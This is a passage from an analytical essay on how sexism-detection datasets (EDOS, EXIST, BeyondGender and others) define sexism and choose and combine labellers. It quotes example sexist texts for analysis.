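Agreement was 83% among the least hostile students and 72% among the most hostile, but most of that gap arises because the least hostile students answered "sexist" more often. The gap is therefore weak evidence that opponents of feminism are more divided about sexism. The paper's figures for chance agreement imply that the least hostile students answered "sexist" about 88% of the time and the most hostile about 81%. Two people who answered at random at those rates would agree on 79% and 69% of jokes, respectively.

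Students with more hostile attitudes were also less likely to label jokes as sexist, but the correlation was only 0.23, so attitudes explained about 5% of the variation. This is surprisingly low because the six statements include the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory's item about innocent remarks, which partly reflects how narrowly a person defines sexism.

Chulvi and colleagues argue that the disagreement is social rather than individual because adding labellers beyond about 12 doesn't increase it. They drew 10,000 random samples of each size from 3 to 45 students and measured agreement in each. The range of results narrowed as the samples grew, but more slowly beyond 12.

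This would happen whatever caused the disagreement. Even if each student had a private sense of humour unrelated to sex, politics or upbringing, the average agreement between pairs of students would still be about the same in small and large samples, and larger samples would estimate it more precisely.

The number 12 probably reflects the range of sample sizes plotted rather than anything about the students. The uncertainty of an estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A common way to locate the bend in such a curve is to find the point farthest from a straight line between its ends. When the curve is plotted from 3 to 45, that point is at 13. Extending the plot to 100 moves it to 22.

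The researchers also divided the students into four groups, by hostility to feminism and by readiness to label the jokes sexist. They interpret high agreement within a group as a sign of a clear social position and low agreement as a sign of a changing one. The shares of "sexist" answers and the last column below are calculated from their figures.

| Hostility to feminism | Readiness to label jokes sexist | Students | "Sexist" answers | Actual agreement | Agreement if answers were random at that rate |
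|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 26 | 91% | 87% | 83% |
| Low | Low | 17 | 68% | 65% | 57% |
| High | High | 12 | 91% | 86% | 84% |
| High | Low | 21 | 76% | 68% | 64% |

The two groups with high agreement are the two that the researchers selected for saying "sexist" often. Two students who each call 91% of the jokes sexist must agree on at least 82% of them, even if they never reject the same joke. The high agreement is therefore largely a result of how the researchers formed the groups, and it needs no explanation in terms of social positions. (Groups based on labelling habits can still help with prediction. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* reports that they worked better than demographic groups for that purpose.)

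The researchers most often found that it takes 11 labellers to represent all four groups. They used samples of 2 to 45 this time, and the square-root curve over that range bends at 11.

Better evidence for a social explanation would be that labeling follows social divisions. The four groups differed in sex and politics, but hostility to feminism could produce that difference even if labeling were unrelated to either. If we ignore hostility and divide the students only by how readily they called jokes sexist, each half has 38 students. The half that used the label more readily included 7 of the 16 students who placed themselves on the right and 17 of the 28 on the left. It also included 6 of the 18 men and 32 of the 58 women. Both differences are in the expected direction, but with so few students either could easily be chance.

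Disagreement about sexism may well be social, but testing that would need a different design. Researchers could mix in jokes that aren't sexist, so that a student who answers "sexist" to everything doesn't look perceptive. They could also have the same students label the jokes again a month later, to separate random changes in their answers from stable differences between students. Stable differences could reflect either social position or individual judgement, so the researchers could then check whether they followed sex, politics or experience.

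## Writing the definition into labelling guidelines

Dataset builders have to write down what labellers should look for, but many write very little. Abercrombie, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Resources for Automated Identification of Online Gender-Based Violence*, reviewed 63 datasets and found that most of the 28 that name sexism as their target describe it superficially, for example as "hate against women".

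A labeller can apply a theory of sexism once somebody turns it into a question about a text. Under an attitude-based definition, the labeller decides whether the author expresses a prejudiced belief or ill will toward one sex. Under a structural definition, she decides whether the text justifies or enforces an arrangement that leaves one sex with less money, freedom or authority. Under a perception-based definition, she reports her own reaction, or predicts the reaction of the woman the text concerns, instead of answering a question about the text. The main datasets mix the questions about attitudes and structure, and add some categories that don't clearly follow from either.

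### From a list of offences to a codebook

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, labelled 16,914 tweets as sexist, racist or neither, 3,383 of them as sexist. They derived their eleven criteria partly from common sense and partly by reversing an essay by Peggy McIntosh about the everyday privileges of white people. If being listened to is a privilege, for instance, trying to silence someone is an offence. A tweet meets the criteria if, for example, it contains a sexist or racist slur, seeks to silence a minority, negatively stereotypes one, or "defends xenophobia or sexism".

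These are the most structural of the main guidelines, because they concern how people keep a less powerful group down. But they leave a lot to the labeller's judgement. Women aren't a minority in number, so the labeller has to read "minority" as a group with less power. The criterion about defending sexism is useful only to someone who already knows what sexism is. And "Her place is in the home" might not meet any of the criteria if the speaker meant it as praise, since only negative stereotypes count.

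An outside reviewer checked the labels and mostly agreed with them (kappa was 0.84), but 85% of the disagreements were about sexism. Almost all of her changes turned a sexist or racist label into "neither". In one disputed tweet, the writer told Kat, a contestant on an Australian cooking show, that everyone else had fought hard too ("It's not just you, Kat"). Waseem and Hovy thought the tweet singled out a woman, while the reviewer thought it was about the contestants' hard work. When context was missing, Waseem and Hovy tended to choose "sexist", a default that affects many labels but isn't among the eleven criteria.

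Samory, Sen and colleagues started from psychology instead. For *Call me sexist, but*, they collected 941 statements from questionnaires such as the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, and kept 764 after removing duplicates and statements that were too specific, for example to one country. From the best-known questionnaires they drew up four categories of sexist content:

- **Behavioural expectations** prescribe how women or men should behave, for example that girls shouldn't commentate on football.
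- **Stereotypes and comparisons** describe supposed differences, as in "Men are better leaders than women."
- **Endorsements of inequality** accept that the sexes are unequal and defend it, for example by saying that employers should prefer men for many jobs.
- **Denial of inequality and rejection of feminism** includes the claim that women seek special favours in the name of equality.

"Her place is in the home" fits the category of behavioural expectations, whether or not the speaker is hostile. Labellers rate the wording of a message separately from its content.

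Someone who agrees with a statement on a questionnaire is expressing a belief, but someone who posts the same sentence may be quoting or mocking it. To account for this, the codebook has labellers answer "not sexist" unless a message directly states a sexist opinion. They would therefore give that label to a post in which a woman repeats her boss's sexist remark.

Crowdworkers mostly agreed with psychologists about which statements are sexist, but agreed less with the researchers about why. Five crowdworkers labelled each of the 764 statements, and the majority label matched the questionnaires for 743. Most of the other 21 expressed benevolent sexism or sexism against men. In a test with 91 sexist statements, the majority nearly always chose the same category as the researchers for statements about expectations and stereotypes, but only about half the time for statements in the two categories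 about inequality.

### What happened to older labels

Samory's team then had crowdworkers apply the codebook to tweets that other researchers had labelled. These came from Waseem and Hovy's dataset and from a set that Jha and Mamidi had published in 2017 as examples of benevolent sexism. The team also collected new tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but". Five people labelled each tweet, and it counted as sexist if at least three of them found it so.

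| Tweets | Earlier label | Number relabelled | Sexist under the codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, sexist | Sexist | 678 | 278 (41%) |
| Jha and Mamidi, benevolent | Sexist | 678 | 183 (27%) |
| Waseem and Hovy, neither | Not sexist | 678 | 8 (1%) |
| "Call me sexist, but" | None | 1,280 | 773 (60%) |

A detector that flagged exactly the tweets Waseem and Hovy had called sexist would have perfect precision by their labels, but only about 0.41 by the codebook.

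Many of the tweets that lost their sexist label were abusive in other ways. One hoped that a bus would hit Kat, the cooking contestant, and then reverse over her. Under the codebook, that tweet is offensive but not sexist, because nothing in it is about her sex. Waseem and Hovy could reply that the show prompted a lot of abuse of its female contestants, and that this abuse is sexist as a whole even if many of the individual tweets look like ordinary insults.

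Samory's team describe most of these tweets as mislabelled, which is true only if the new codebook defines sexism correctly. The relabelling also used different annotators and a different voting rule, so some tweets might have lost their label even under the old criteria.

The tweets containing "call me sexist, but" allow a rough comparison between perception and attitude. The people who posted them expected, or pretended to expect, that others would call them sexist, but labellers using the codebook judged about 40% of the tweets not sexist. The team removed the phrase before labelling because, in a pilot study, people who saw it were more likely to call the rest of the tweet sexist.

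### Editing the sexism out of a sentence

A detector can match its labels without having learned the definition behind them. To test for this, Samory's team asked crowdworkers to change sexist messages as little as possible so that they were no longer sexist but still made sense. For example, a worker could fix "Women are usually not as smart as men" by deleting "not" or by replacing "smart" with "tall". The workers produced 2,247 edits.

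The team trained a simple model, which weighs single words, on the relabelled older tweets. Its F1 was about 0.90 on other tweets of the same kind, but fell below 0.70 when the researchers replaced the non-sexist test tweets with edited ones. The model had apparently learned to detect the topic more than the belief. In the older data, the sexist tweets are about women and most of the others are not, so even a rule that flags every tweet with a gendered word, such as "mother" or "waitress", reaches a macro-F1 of 0.73 on the original labels.

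Adding edited messages to the training data maintained or improved the models' scores on the edited tests without lowering their scores on ordinary tweets. But the best model trained on the combined data had a macro-F1 of only 0.63 on the questionnaire statements, which psychologists had written to express sexism as clearly as possible. Those statements are calm and grammatical, unlike most tweets. Perspective, the toxicity service, performed worst on the tweets because its scores mainly track aggressive wording.

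The edit about height also shows that the codebook relies on labellers' common sense to decide which differences between the sexes are real. "Women are usually not as tall as men" compares the sexes, and the category for stereotypes covers comparisons. The sentence falls outside the category only because the category is limited to properties that "supposedly" separate men from women, and this difference is real. That is easy to decide for height, but much harder for a claim about women's interest in engineering.

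### Abuse of women or contempt for either sex

EDOS covers only abuse of women, including abuse that combines sex with another characteristic, such as abuse of Muslim women. Kirk and colleagues divide it into four categories and then into eleven narrower ones. Across the whole dataset, 4,854 of the 20,000 texts are sexist:

| Category | Texts | Example of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and incitement | 443 | Wanting to hurt women, or encouraging others to |
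| Derogation | 2,271 | Insults and demeaning claims about women |
| Animosity | 1,665 | Stereotypes, casual slurs, backhanded compliments |
| Prejudiced discussion | 475 | Denying or defending discrimination |

Kirk and colleagues chose not to sort texts by the speaker's motive or the effect on the recipient. They argue that motive is hard to judge from a post and that harm varies from person to person. These are practical reasons for avoiding both attitudes and perceptions, but some of the narrower categories still depend on intent. For instance, a gendered slur is "casual" if the writer doesn't use it to intentionally attack women.

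EDOS includes benevolent sexism under the category of backhanded compliments. The example for that category, about women being delicate flowers, could almost come from the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory. But only 91 texts have this label, about 2% of the sexist ones, so a model trained on EDOS has very few examples of it to learn from.

*BeyondGender* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines sexism as prejudice or discrimination based on sex or gender, whichever sex it concerns. Telling someone to do all the heavy lifting because he is a man therefore counts as sexist. Labellers also record whether each sexist comment expresses misogyny, misandry (hatred of, contempt for or prejudice against men), both or neither.

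Of the researchers' 7,745 sexist comments, 5,459 express misogyny and 1,554 misandry. Misogyny is about five times as common as misandry in the English comments. The Chinese comments are almost evenly split, with 619 expressing misogyny and 600 misandry. These counts depend heavily on where the researchers collected comments, so they are weak evidence about English or Chinese speakers in general. But the choice between a symmetrical definition and one limited to women would affect a far larger share of the Chinese labels.

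A sexist comment about men can express contempt for women. In the English test set, 47% of the sexist comments about men expressed misogyny and only 34% misandry, presumably in part because labellers counted contempt for "feminine" qualities in a man as misogyny. A structural theorist would agree with that label, since mocking a man for being like a woman implies that women are worth less.

The same theorist would object to the list of signs of misandry, which includes "women's anger against their oppressors". Anyone who calls men oppressors has already accepted much of the structural account, and on that account the anger may be justified. The list also includes words such as "mansplaining". EDOS has a category for condescending explanations to women, which its builders explain with the same word. So a woman who tells a man to stop mansplaining is complaining about a recognised kind of sexism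 under EDOS, but showing a sign of misandry under the other guidelines.

In other respects *BeyondGender* is narrower than EDOS. Luo and colleagues think earlier dataset builders labelled texts as sexist too freely, which leads to false positives and may discourage people from discussing gender at all. They relabelled about 4,800 EDOS texts under stricter rules. A discussion of inequality doesn't count as sexist unless the writer shows prejudice, and a gendered insult doesn't count if it is over something unrelated to gender. The rule about insults matters because casual gendered slurs account for 910 of EDOS's sexist texts, or 19%.

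### Whether a complaint about sexism is positive

Under EXIST's first question, tweets that describe or criticise sexism also get the label "sexist". Plaza and colleagues' examples include a tweet about a woman who dozes on the subway and wakes to find a stranger's hand on her leg, and another that begins, "As usual, the woman was the one quitting her job". Under the separate labels for intention, the subway tweet is "reported", the tweet about the job is "judgemental", and a tweet that is sexist in its own right is "direct".

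Labelling a report of sexism as sexist makes sense if the aim is to find out how much sexism women experience, because a researcher who excluded a report of groping would miss the event. The same label makes much less sense for moderation, because a moderator acting on it would remove the complaint.

The rule also brings perception into the definition. A labeller who reads a woman's tweet saying she lost a promotion because of her sex can't check whether that is true. Marking the tweet as describing a sexist situation means relying on her judgement. Under a rule that covers only sexist authors, the labeller doesn't need to know whether her account is accurate.

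EXIST 2026 has no "reported" class for its memes and videos. A video in which a woman describes harassment without comment has to go under "direct" or "judgemental", and "judgemental" is plainly the closer of the two. (The website describes the first question as whether a meme describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour, and omits memes that are sexist themselves. That must be a slip, since "direct" is still one of the classes.)

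*Beyond Binary Classification* treats criticism and reports of sexism as separate non-sexist categories, and its labellers found both difficult to recognise. When they watched the full videos, their agreement (kappa) was 0.67 to 0.85 on whether a video was sexist, but 0.38 to 0.55 on criticism and 0.09 to 0.46 on reports. Kappa tends to be low for rare categories, which may explain some of the gap. Still, anyone who plans to use EXIST's data for moderation and remove the complaints afterwards could have the same difficulty, because removing them requires the same kind of judgement.

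An unusual definition can also make a model look worse than it is. In *When in Doubt, Consult*, Alajmi and Pergola (2025) gave GPT-5.2, a general language model that newer ones have since replaced, a simple prompt for EXIST's first question. Its F1 for the positive class was 0.70, while their own system, trained on EXIST's labels, reached 0.82. Training helps for many reasons, but one may be that a model can learn from the labels that complaints about sexism count as positive, which it would be unlikely to guess from the word "sexist".

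### Texts that present men as victims

One of EXIST's five categories, "ideological and inequality", covers texts that discredit the feminist movement, deny that women and men are unequal, or "present men as victims of gender-based oppression". EDOS similarly includes "the ideology of male victimhood" under prejudiced discussion. One example of sexism in *Beyond Binary Classification* is a video claiming that Spain has more than 500 laws and measures that discriminate against men.

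The idea comes largely from research on neosexism, the resentment of women's demands that Tougas and colleagues measured. In *Annotating Online Misogyny*, Zeinert, Inie and Derczynski made neosexism a category for labelling Danish posts, with "presenting men as victims" as one of its forms. Neosexism was the most common kind of misogyny in their data, accounting for about 1,300 of roughly 2,000 misogynistic posts. The writer of one example asks for research showing that childbirth is why mothers miss out on promotions. The writer may well have been sneering, but a sincere reader of the research on promotions could have made the same request.

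A post might say, "Only men get conscripted, and that's sexist." On Benatar's definition, the post correctly identifies sexism unless the state can justify conscripting only men. Under EXIST's categories, the post itself would probably be labelled sexist because it presents men as the victims of unequal treatment. It couldn't count as a report of sexism, since the "reported" class covers only situations that women suffer. A complaint about a state pension that starts later for men would be treated the same way. EXIST's builders have therefore taken a side in the dispute about whether men can be victims of sexism, and every labeller who follows the category applies their view.

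There is a reasonable case for the category, because people who post that men are the real victims often mean that women have nothing to complain about, and builders who search antifeminist forums and hashtags will find many such posts. The label "sexist" will often be a correct prediction about the author. But one post, like one answer on the neosexism scale, is weak evidence of the author's wider attitude.

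A better rule would have labellers check whether the post denies or excuses the unfair treatment of women. It would still cover "Men are the ones who are oppressed, so stop whining about your pay", but not the bare complaint about conscription. EDOS comes closer to this rule than EXIST, since its category covers denying discrimination and justifying sexist treatment. Labellers would then disagree about posts that only hint at a denial, but at least they would be disagreeing about what the post means.

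### Official and platform definitions

Governments and platforms write definitions for other purposes. The best known is in the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2019)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2019). It is the first internationally agreed definition, according to the Council's web page *Recommendation on Preventing and Combating Sexism*. It requires both the idea that someone is inferior because of their sex and a harmful purpose or effect. The Recommendation lists five kinds of effect, including a hostile environment and "maintaining and reinforcing gender stereotypes".

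The Recommendation describes sexism as a product of historically unequal power and lists a structural level alongside the individual and institutional ones, but the definition is narrower. It wouldn't cover Alabama's height rule for prison guards, because officials could write such a rule without thinking women inferior. It also may not cover "Her place is in the home", which reinforces a stereotype, because the speaker could insist that women are different from men but not inferior.

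The European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), an EU agency, has wording that works better for this sentence. Its handbook for EU institutions, *Sexism at work* (2020), links sexism to beliefs about the nature of women and men and the roles they should play. These beliefs can rank one sex above the other, but they don't seem to have to. EIGE's *Where does sexism come from?* describes stereotypes as ideas that "arbitrarily" assign people characteristics and roles because of their sex, and says they can be harmful without being hostile. A labeller would have to decide what is arbitrary, which is about as hard as deciding what is "wrongful". EIGE concedes in *What is the impact of sexism at work?* that people can find it difficult to agree on what counts as sexism.

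Moderators at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, apply a policy against attacks on people because of characteristics that include sex, but Meta has no general rule against sexism. *NaijaHate* (2024), a dataset of Nigerian tweets, uses guidelines adapted partly from an earlier version of that policy. Under these guidelines, an attack includes dehumanising speech, harmful stereotypes, statements of inferiority, expressions of contempt, and calls for exclusion. The guidelines also note that people sometimes share someone else's hate speech to condemn it. EXIST labels posts of this kind as positive.

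In January 2025 Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and loosened it, dropping an explicit ban on comparing women to household objects or property and allowing people to argue for keeping one sex out of military, police and teaching jobs. Under EDOS, a post arguing that women shouldn't be police officers would probably count as support for discrimination, so a detector trained on EDOS would flag posts that Meta's revised rules permit.

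Meta's rules protect people, not ideas, so they did not cover an attack on feminism as a movement, which EXIST's labellers would mark as sexist. The revised policy also made allowances for people who curse at a whole sex after a break-up, so "Men are trash" could be acceptable in a post about a former boyfriend and a violation elsewhere.

### Eight texts under four definitions

The table below applies four definitions to eight invented texts. In the attitude-based column, hostile and benevolent attitudes toward either sex both count as sexist. The labels in the structural column are for a society that disadvantages women. The last column is based on a literal reading of the question that Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest, whether a text refers to a stereotype. A question mark means the answer can't be determined from the text alone.

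| Text | Attitude-based | Perception-based | Structural | Stereotype present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel like hitting the next woman I see." | Yes: ill will toward women | Yes: almost any woman would judge it so | Yes: threats limit where women can safely go | No: it describes no trait or role |
| "You're such a natural mother. You'd be wasted in an office." | Yes: a benevolent belief | ? Depends on how she takes it | Yes: it justifies keeping her out of paid work | Yes: women belong with children |
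| "My boss gave my project to a man because I might get pregnant." | No: the prejudice is the boss's | No: she objects to his decision, and few would object to her post | No: it exposes the disadvantage | Yes: it mentions the belief that mothers are unreliable workers |
| "Men are trash." | Yes: contempt for a sex | ? Depends on whose judgement counts | No: it doesn't help keep women down | ? Depends on what "trash" stands for |
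| "Feminism has done more harm than good." | ? Could be hostility or a political opinion | ? Readers will differ | ? A critic who thinks feminists neglected poor women could write it | No: it is about a movement |
| "Applicants need ten years of unbroken full-time work." | No: it expresses no view of either sex | ? Depends on whether anyone notices the effect | ? Depends on whom it excludes and whether the job needs it | No |
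| "Only men get conscripted, and that's sexist." | No: it objects to unequal treatment | ? Readers will differ | ? Depends on whether the author uses it to dismiss women's complaints | No: it describes a law |
| "She jumped the queue, the bitch." | ? Could be contempt for women or anger at one person | ? Readers will differ | Yes: it punishes her with a word that marks her sex | No |
| **Sexist** | **3** | **1** | **3** | **2** |
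| **No answer from the text** | **2** | **6** | **3** | **1** |

Some of these answers depend on the version of the definition. The compliment drops out of the attitude-based column if sexism requires hatred, and "Men are trash" drops out if sexism can only be against women. It is also debatable whether the insult is sexist under the structural definition, because a single use does little harm and the case for labelling it sexist rests on how often people use it.

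The attitude-based and structural definitions each label three texts as sexist, but they agree on only two, the threat and the compliment. A builder who compared only the totals would miss this. The stereotype rule gives the most definite answers, but two are hard to accept. It labels the threat as not sexist and the text about the woman who lost her project as sexist.

Most of the perception-based column is blank because that definition depends on how people perceive the text, which the text alone doesn't show. A labeller could fill it in with her own reactions, but another labeller would fill it in differently, and neither would be wrong.

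Real guidelines don't exactly match any column of the table. EXIST's labellers should mark the report about the boss, the attack on feminism and the complaint about conscription as positive, though none of the three is a clear positive under the attitude-based, perception-based or structural definition. Two other texts get opposite labels under EDOS and *BeyondGender*. "Men are trash" is sexist only under *BeyondGender*, and the insult to the woman who jumped the queue is sexist only under EDOS.

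Annotators following any of these guidelines are unlikely to label the job advert sexist, though it may do more harm to women than most of the other texts. To decide whether it is sexist, they would need to know how many qualified women have taken a break to care for children, and whether people who took one do the job any worse.

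## Choosing the labellers and combining their answers

Guidelines leave many texts undecided, but a labeller still has to pick an answer. If the guidelines don't settle whether "You're such a natural mother. You'd be wasted in an office" is sexist, the answer may depend on the labeller's own experience and opinions. Builders have chosen their labellers in quite different ways.

### Four ways to recruit labellers

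Kirk and colleagues hired only women to label EDOS, partly to reduce bias in the labels and partly to involve the people sexist content harms in building the dataset. All 19 women had labelled hate speech before, and each had to pass a test on 200 texts with reference labels. Of the 12 who answered a survey about themselves, 11 had a degree, 11 were 30 or younger, and seven had personally been targets of online sexism.

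EXIST's organisers balance their labellers by gender and age instead. The labellers for its English tweets were 174 women and 174 men. For the videos, Plaza and colleagues paired each female student with a male one to avoid bias. This design treats men's and women's judgements as equally good evidence, which the EDOS design doesn't. The balance covers only some characteristics, since about three quarters of the tweet labellers identified as white.

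Zeerak Waseem recruited feminist and anti-racist activists for "Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?" (2016) and compared their labels with those of crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. The crowd workers were more likely to label a tweet as hateful. Detectors trained on the activists' labels performed better, though this may only mean that the activists were more consistent.

Kirk and colleagues found an extreme version of the same pattern when 176 crowd workers labelled their 200 test texts, with seven labels per text. The majority label was right for 96% of the sexist texts but only 4% of the non-sexist ones, so the crowd called about 192 of the 200 texts sexist. The trained women's majority label was right 96% of the time, but the comparison is biased in their favour because they were hired for doing well on what seems to be the same test.

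The crowd's result is also so lopsided that the task may have been flawed. Abercrombie, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence*, gave EDOS's instructions to 41 other crowd workers in the UK. By majority vote, they labelled only 127 of 400 texts sexist, compared with 108 in the original EDOS labels. The totals are close, but the two sets of labels agreed on only 73% of the texts, so about 63 texts gained the label "sexist" and about 44 lost it.

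In all these projects, labellers apply a definition that somebody else wrote. Muhammad, Hassan and Inuwa-Dutse (2025), in *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa*, instead asked 66 native speakers of Hausa, a major West African language, to define sexism and give examples. The definitions mostly concerned discrimination (43%), inequality or bias (26%) and stereotyping (20%). One example, "A woman is best suited to the home", is almost the same as "Her place is in the home". The researchers then added translated texts from EDOS, relabelled to fit local norms.

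Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that only 12.9% of their participants were women. How much this matters depends on the definition of sexism. Men can report which stereotypes are common among Hausa speakers about as well as women can. But if something is sexist when the women it affects judge it so, most of the participants were the wrong people to ask.

### Standpoint theory

Sandra Harding and other feminist philosophers developed standpoint theory, which offers a reason to prefer labellers who have experienced sexism. The argument goes roughly like this:

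1. What people notice depends partly on their position in society.
2. People with little power have to understand those with more, because their jobs or safety can depend on it. The powerful have less need to understand them in return. A secretary, for example, usually knows more about her boss's moods than he knows about hers.
3. People in the weaker position are therefore better placed to notice how the arrangement works, including the parts that nobody states openly.

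Experience of sexism plausibly helps people recognise its subtle forms. A woman who has been told she is a natural mother, and then watched a man get the promotion, has a reason to notice the next such compliment. Abercrombie and colleagues describe a strong version of the theory, in which only people with relevant experience can recognise subtle abuse such as stereotypes. That is hard to believe, since a man can learn from a book that the compliment expresses a stereotype.

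The obvious objection is that women disagree with each other. In Chulvi and colleagues' study, the half of the students who were less ready to call jokes sexist included nearly as many women as the other half. The women who labelled texts for EDOS also disagreed, despite training and shared guidelines, so the project needed experts to decide contested texts.

Disagreement alone doesn't refute the theory, which only requires experienced labellers to be right more often than inexperienced ones. Doctors, for example, disagree about X-rays but still read them better than other people do. Testing the theory requires correct labels from some other source. For a height rule, researchers could count the people it excludes, but they have nothing similar to count for a compliment, so the correct labels would have to come from people's judgements again.

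Standpoint theorists also deny that a standpoint comes automatically with being a woman. People achieve one by reflecting on their experiences, usually together. The Harvard engineers who saw no discrimination in the missing restrooms had the experience but hadn't achieved a standpoint. This reply supports choosing activists as labellers over women in general, but builders must still decide who has reflected enough. They may be tempted to choose women who already agree with them, and a screening test based on the researchers' own answers partly selects for that agreement.

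Another reply is that women occupy different social positions. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins describes a "matrix of domination" in which race, class and sex combine, so a Black woman may notice things that a white woman misses. Builders could allow for this by recruiting labellers from more specific groups. But women of the same race and class also disagree, and if builders kept dividing the groups, they would end up with individuals.

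The argument from fairness doesn't depend on agreement, just as the right to vote doesn't depend on voters agreeing. Its drawback is that a women-only team has to read thousands of posts that attack women, some of them threats. A labeller who follows EDOS's guidelines as instructed can use her experience only to interpret a text or fill a gap in the rules, so builders who want her own view of what is sexist would have to ask for it.

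### How much gender, age and attitudes explain

The evidence so far suggests that a person's sex is a poor predictor of how they label, so choosing an all-female team instead of a balanced one may not change many labels.

Abercrombie and colleagues tested this with their 41 crowd workers (16 women, 24 men and one who was neither). Before labelling, the workers filled in two short attitude scales. One measured right-wing authoritarianism, which earlier research links to benevolent sexism. The other measured social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups, which research links to hostile views of women. The researchers then correlated each characteristic with the share of texts a worker called sexist.

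| Characteristic | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | −0.40 | 0.08 |
| Age | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Being white | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Right-wing politics | −0.21 | 0.39 |
| Authoritarianism | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Social dominance orientation | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Only ethnicity was statistically significant. Including sexuality, the researchers tested seven characteristics, and if none were related to the labels, at least one would still appear significant about 30% of the time. Women tended to call fewer texts sexist than men did, though this could easily be chance. Even a real difference wouldn't contradict standpoint theory, because someone who recognises sexism well may also be better at recognising its absence.

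The null results are weak evidence too. The p-values fit samples of about 20 people for sex, age and ethnicity and about 14 for the attitude scales, so many of the 41 workers seem to be missing from the analysis. With 20 people, researchers would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about three times out of four. The workers were also unanimous on just five of the 400 texts, and their overall agreement was barely above chance (0.11 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa). If some of them answered carelessly, that would hide any real link between their labels and their attitudes. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a study by Hettiachchi and colleagues in which crowd workers who scored lower on benevolent sexism agreed more with experts.

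*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, from August 2026, runs a larger test on EXIST's data. It divides the 348 people who labelled English tweets into three groups by how they labelled, mainly how often they answered "sexist" and how often they agreed with the majority. On average, the groups called 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets sexist. The researchers found no statistically significant link between a person's group and their sex, age, ethnicity, education or country.

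They measured the strength of each link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. V was below 0.07 for gender and age, the two characteristics that EXIST balances. It was highest for ethnicity, at 0.13, but V tends to be larger by chance when a characteristic has many categories. An earlier study by some of the same researchers estimated that demographic characteristics explain about 8% of the variation in sexism labels.

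Sex may still matter despite these results. A man and a woman who each call 44% of tweets sexist would probably be in the same group even if they chose quite different tweets. In Becker and Swim's German experiment, women and men differed over benevolent incidents but not overall. A study of labellers that compared only overall rates could easily miss such a difference. Builders who care about compliments like the one about the natural mother should compare women's and men's answers on those texts separately from the rest.

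### Majority labels, soft labels and juries

Builders also have to turn several answers into something a detector can learn. Suppose four of six labellers call a tweet sexist. The majority label is "sexist", and training on it pushes the detector's probability towards 1, just as a unanimous vote would. The soft label is 4/6, or about 0.67. A common way to train on it is to minimise this penalty, called cross-entropy:

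penalty = −[s × log(q) + (1 − s) × log(1 − q)]

Here s is the share of labellers who answered "sexist" and q is the detector's probability. The penalty is lowest when q equals s, so the detector learns to predict how divided the labellers were.

The choice affects which detector looks best. In *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026) describe a system they trained on soft labels for memes. Its best run came fourth when the organisers compared probabilities with vote shares, but 14th when they compared yes-or-no answers with majority labels.

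A soft label based on six people is an imprecise estimate of what a larger population thinks. If three of the six answer "sexist", the share in the population they came from could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. A soft label also doesn't show who disagreed. It is 0.5 when three women say yes and three men say no, and also when the split has nothing to do with sex.

To keep that information, builders can train a model with a separate output for each labeller, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran did in "Dealing with Disagreements" (2022). Everyone's labels train the shared part of the model, which processes the text, and each person's labels train the output that predicts their answers. This requires enough answers from each person, but EXIST's labellers saw only about 57 tweets each.

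*Learning Sexism Detection* addresses the shortage by training one language model for each of its three groups. In one version, the last stage of training used only tweets on which the groups disagreed, and each model learned its own group's answers. Two of the models ended up exaggerating their groups' tendencies. The model for the group that rarely answered "sexist" gave that answer for 1.5% of test tweets, against a target of 21.5%, and the model for the opposite group did so for 95.3%, against a target of 63.5%. A majority vote of the three models still matched the human majority on 86.6% of tweets, largely because the two extreme models cancelled each other out and the third decided the result, so anyone who checked only the combined answer would have missed the problem. When the researchers also included tweets on which the groups agreed in the last stage, the rates returned to 22.8%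 and 55.0%.

Jury learning, which Gordon, Lam and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the designer choose whose answers count. A model learns to predict how each labeller would answer, using the text, that labeller's past labels and their demographic characteristics. The designer then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws matching labellers, predicts their answers and combines them into a verdict. When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to compose juries for detecting toxic comments, the juries they chose changed 14% of the classifications.

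Specifying a jury makes the choice of judges explicit, and a designer can change it without hiring anyone. But if age and sex predict labels poorly, reserving a seat for "a woman over 45" does little to determine how that juror will vote. A designer could also try several juries and keep the one with the most convenient verdicts.

### What the panel does to one text

Suppose 80% of women and 40% of men would call a certain text sexist. Builders draw labellers at random, and each answers independently. Three women produce the majority label "sexist" if exactly two of them say yes or all three do:

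3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.384 + 0.512 = 0.896

The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

| Panel | Rule | "Sexist" | "Not sexist" | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three women | Two of three | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Two women, one man | Two of three | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| One woman, two men | Two of three | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Three men | Two of three | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Three women, three men | Four of six | 54% | 15% | 30% |
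| Three women | All three, otherwise experts | 51% | 1% | 48% |

The text and the guidelines are the same in every row. MuDAS uses one woman and two men for each dialect, and EXIST's rule for tweets and memes requires four of six votes for a label. Both panels would call this text sexist 54% of the time, but the six-person panel would call it "not sexist" only 15% of the time. It would tie the other 30% of the time, and the text would be removed. Of the texts like this one that kept a label, 78% would be labelled sexist. Under EDOS's rule, the experts would decide almost half the time. They were two of the researchers and two of the most experienced labellers, so on contested texts a detector trained on EDOS largely reproduces the judgement of four people.

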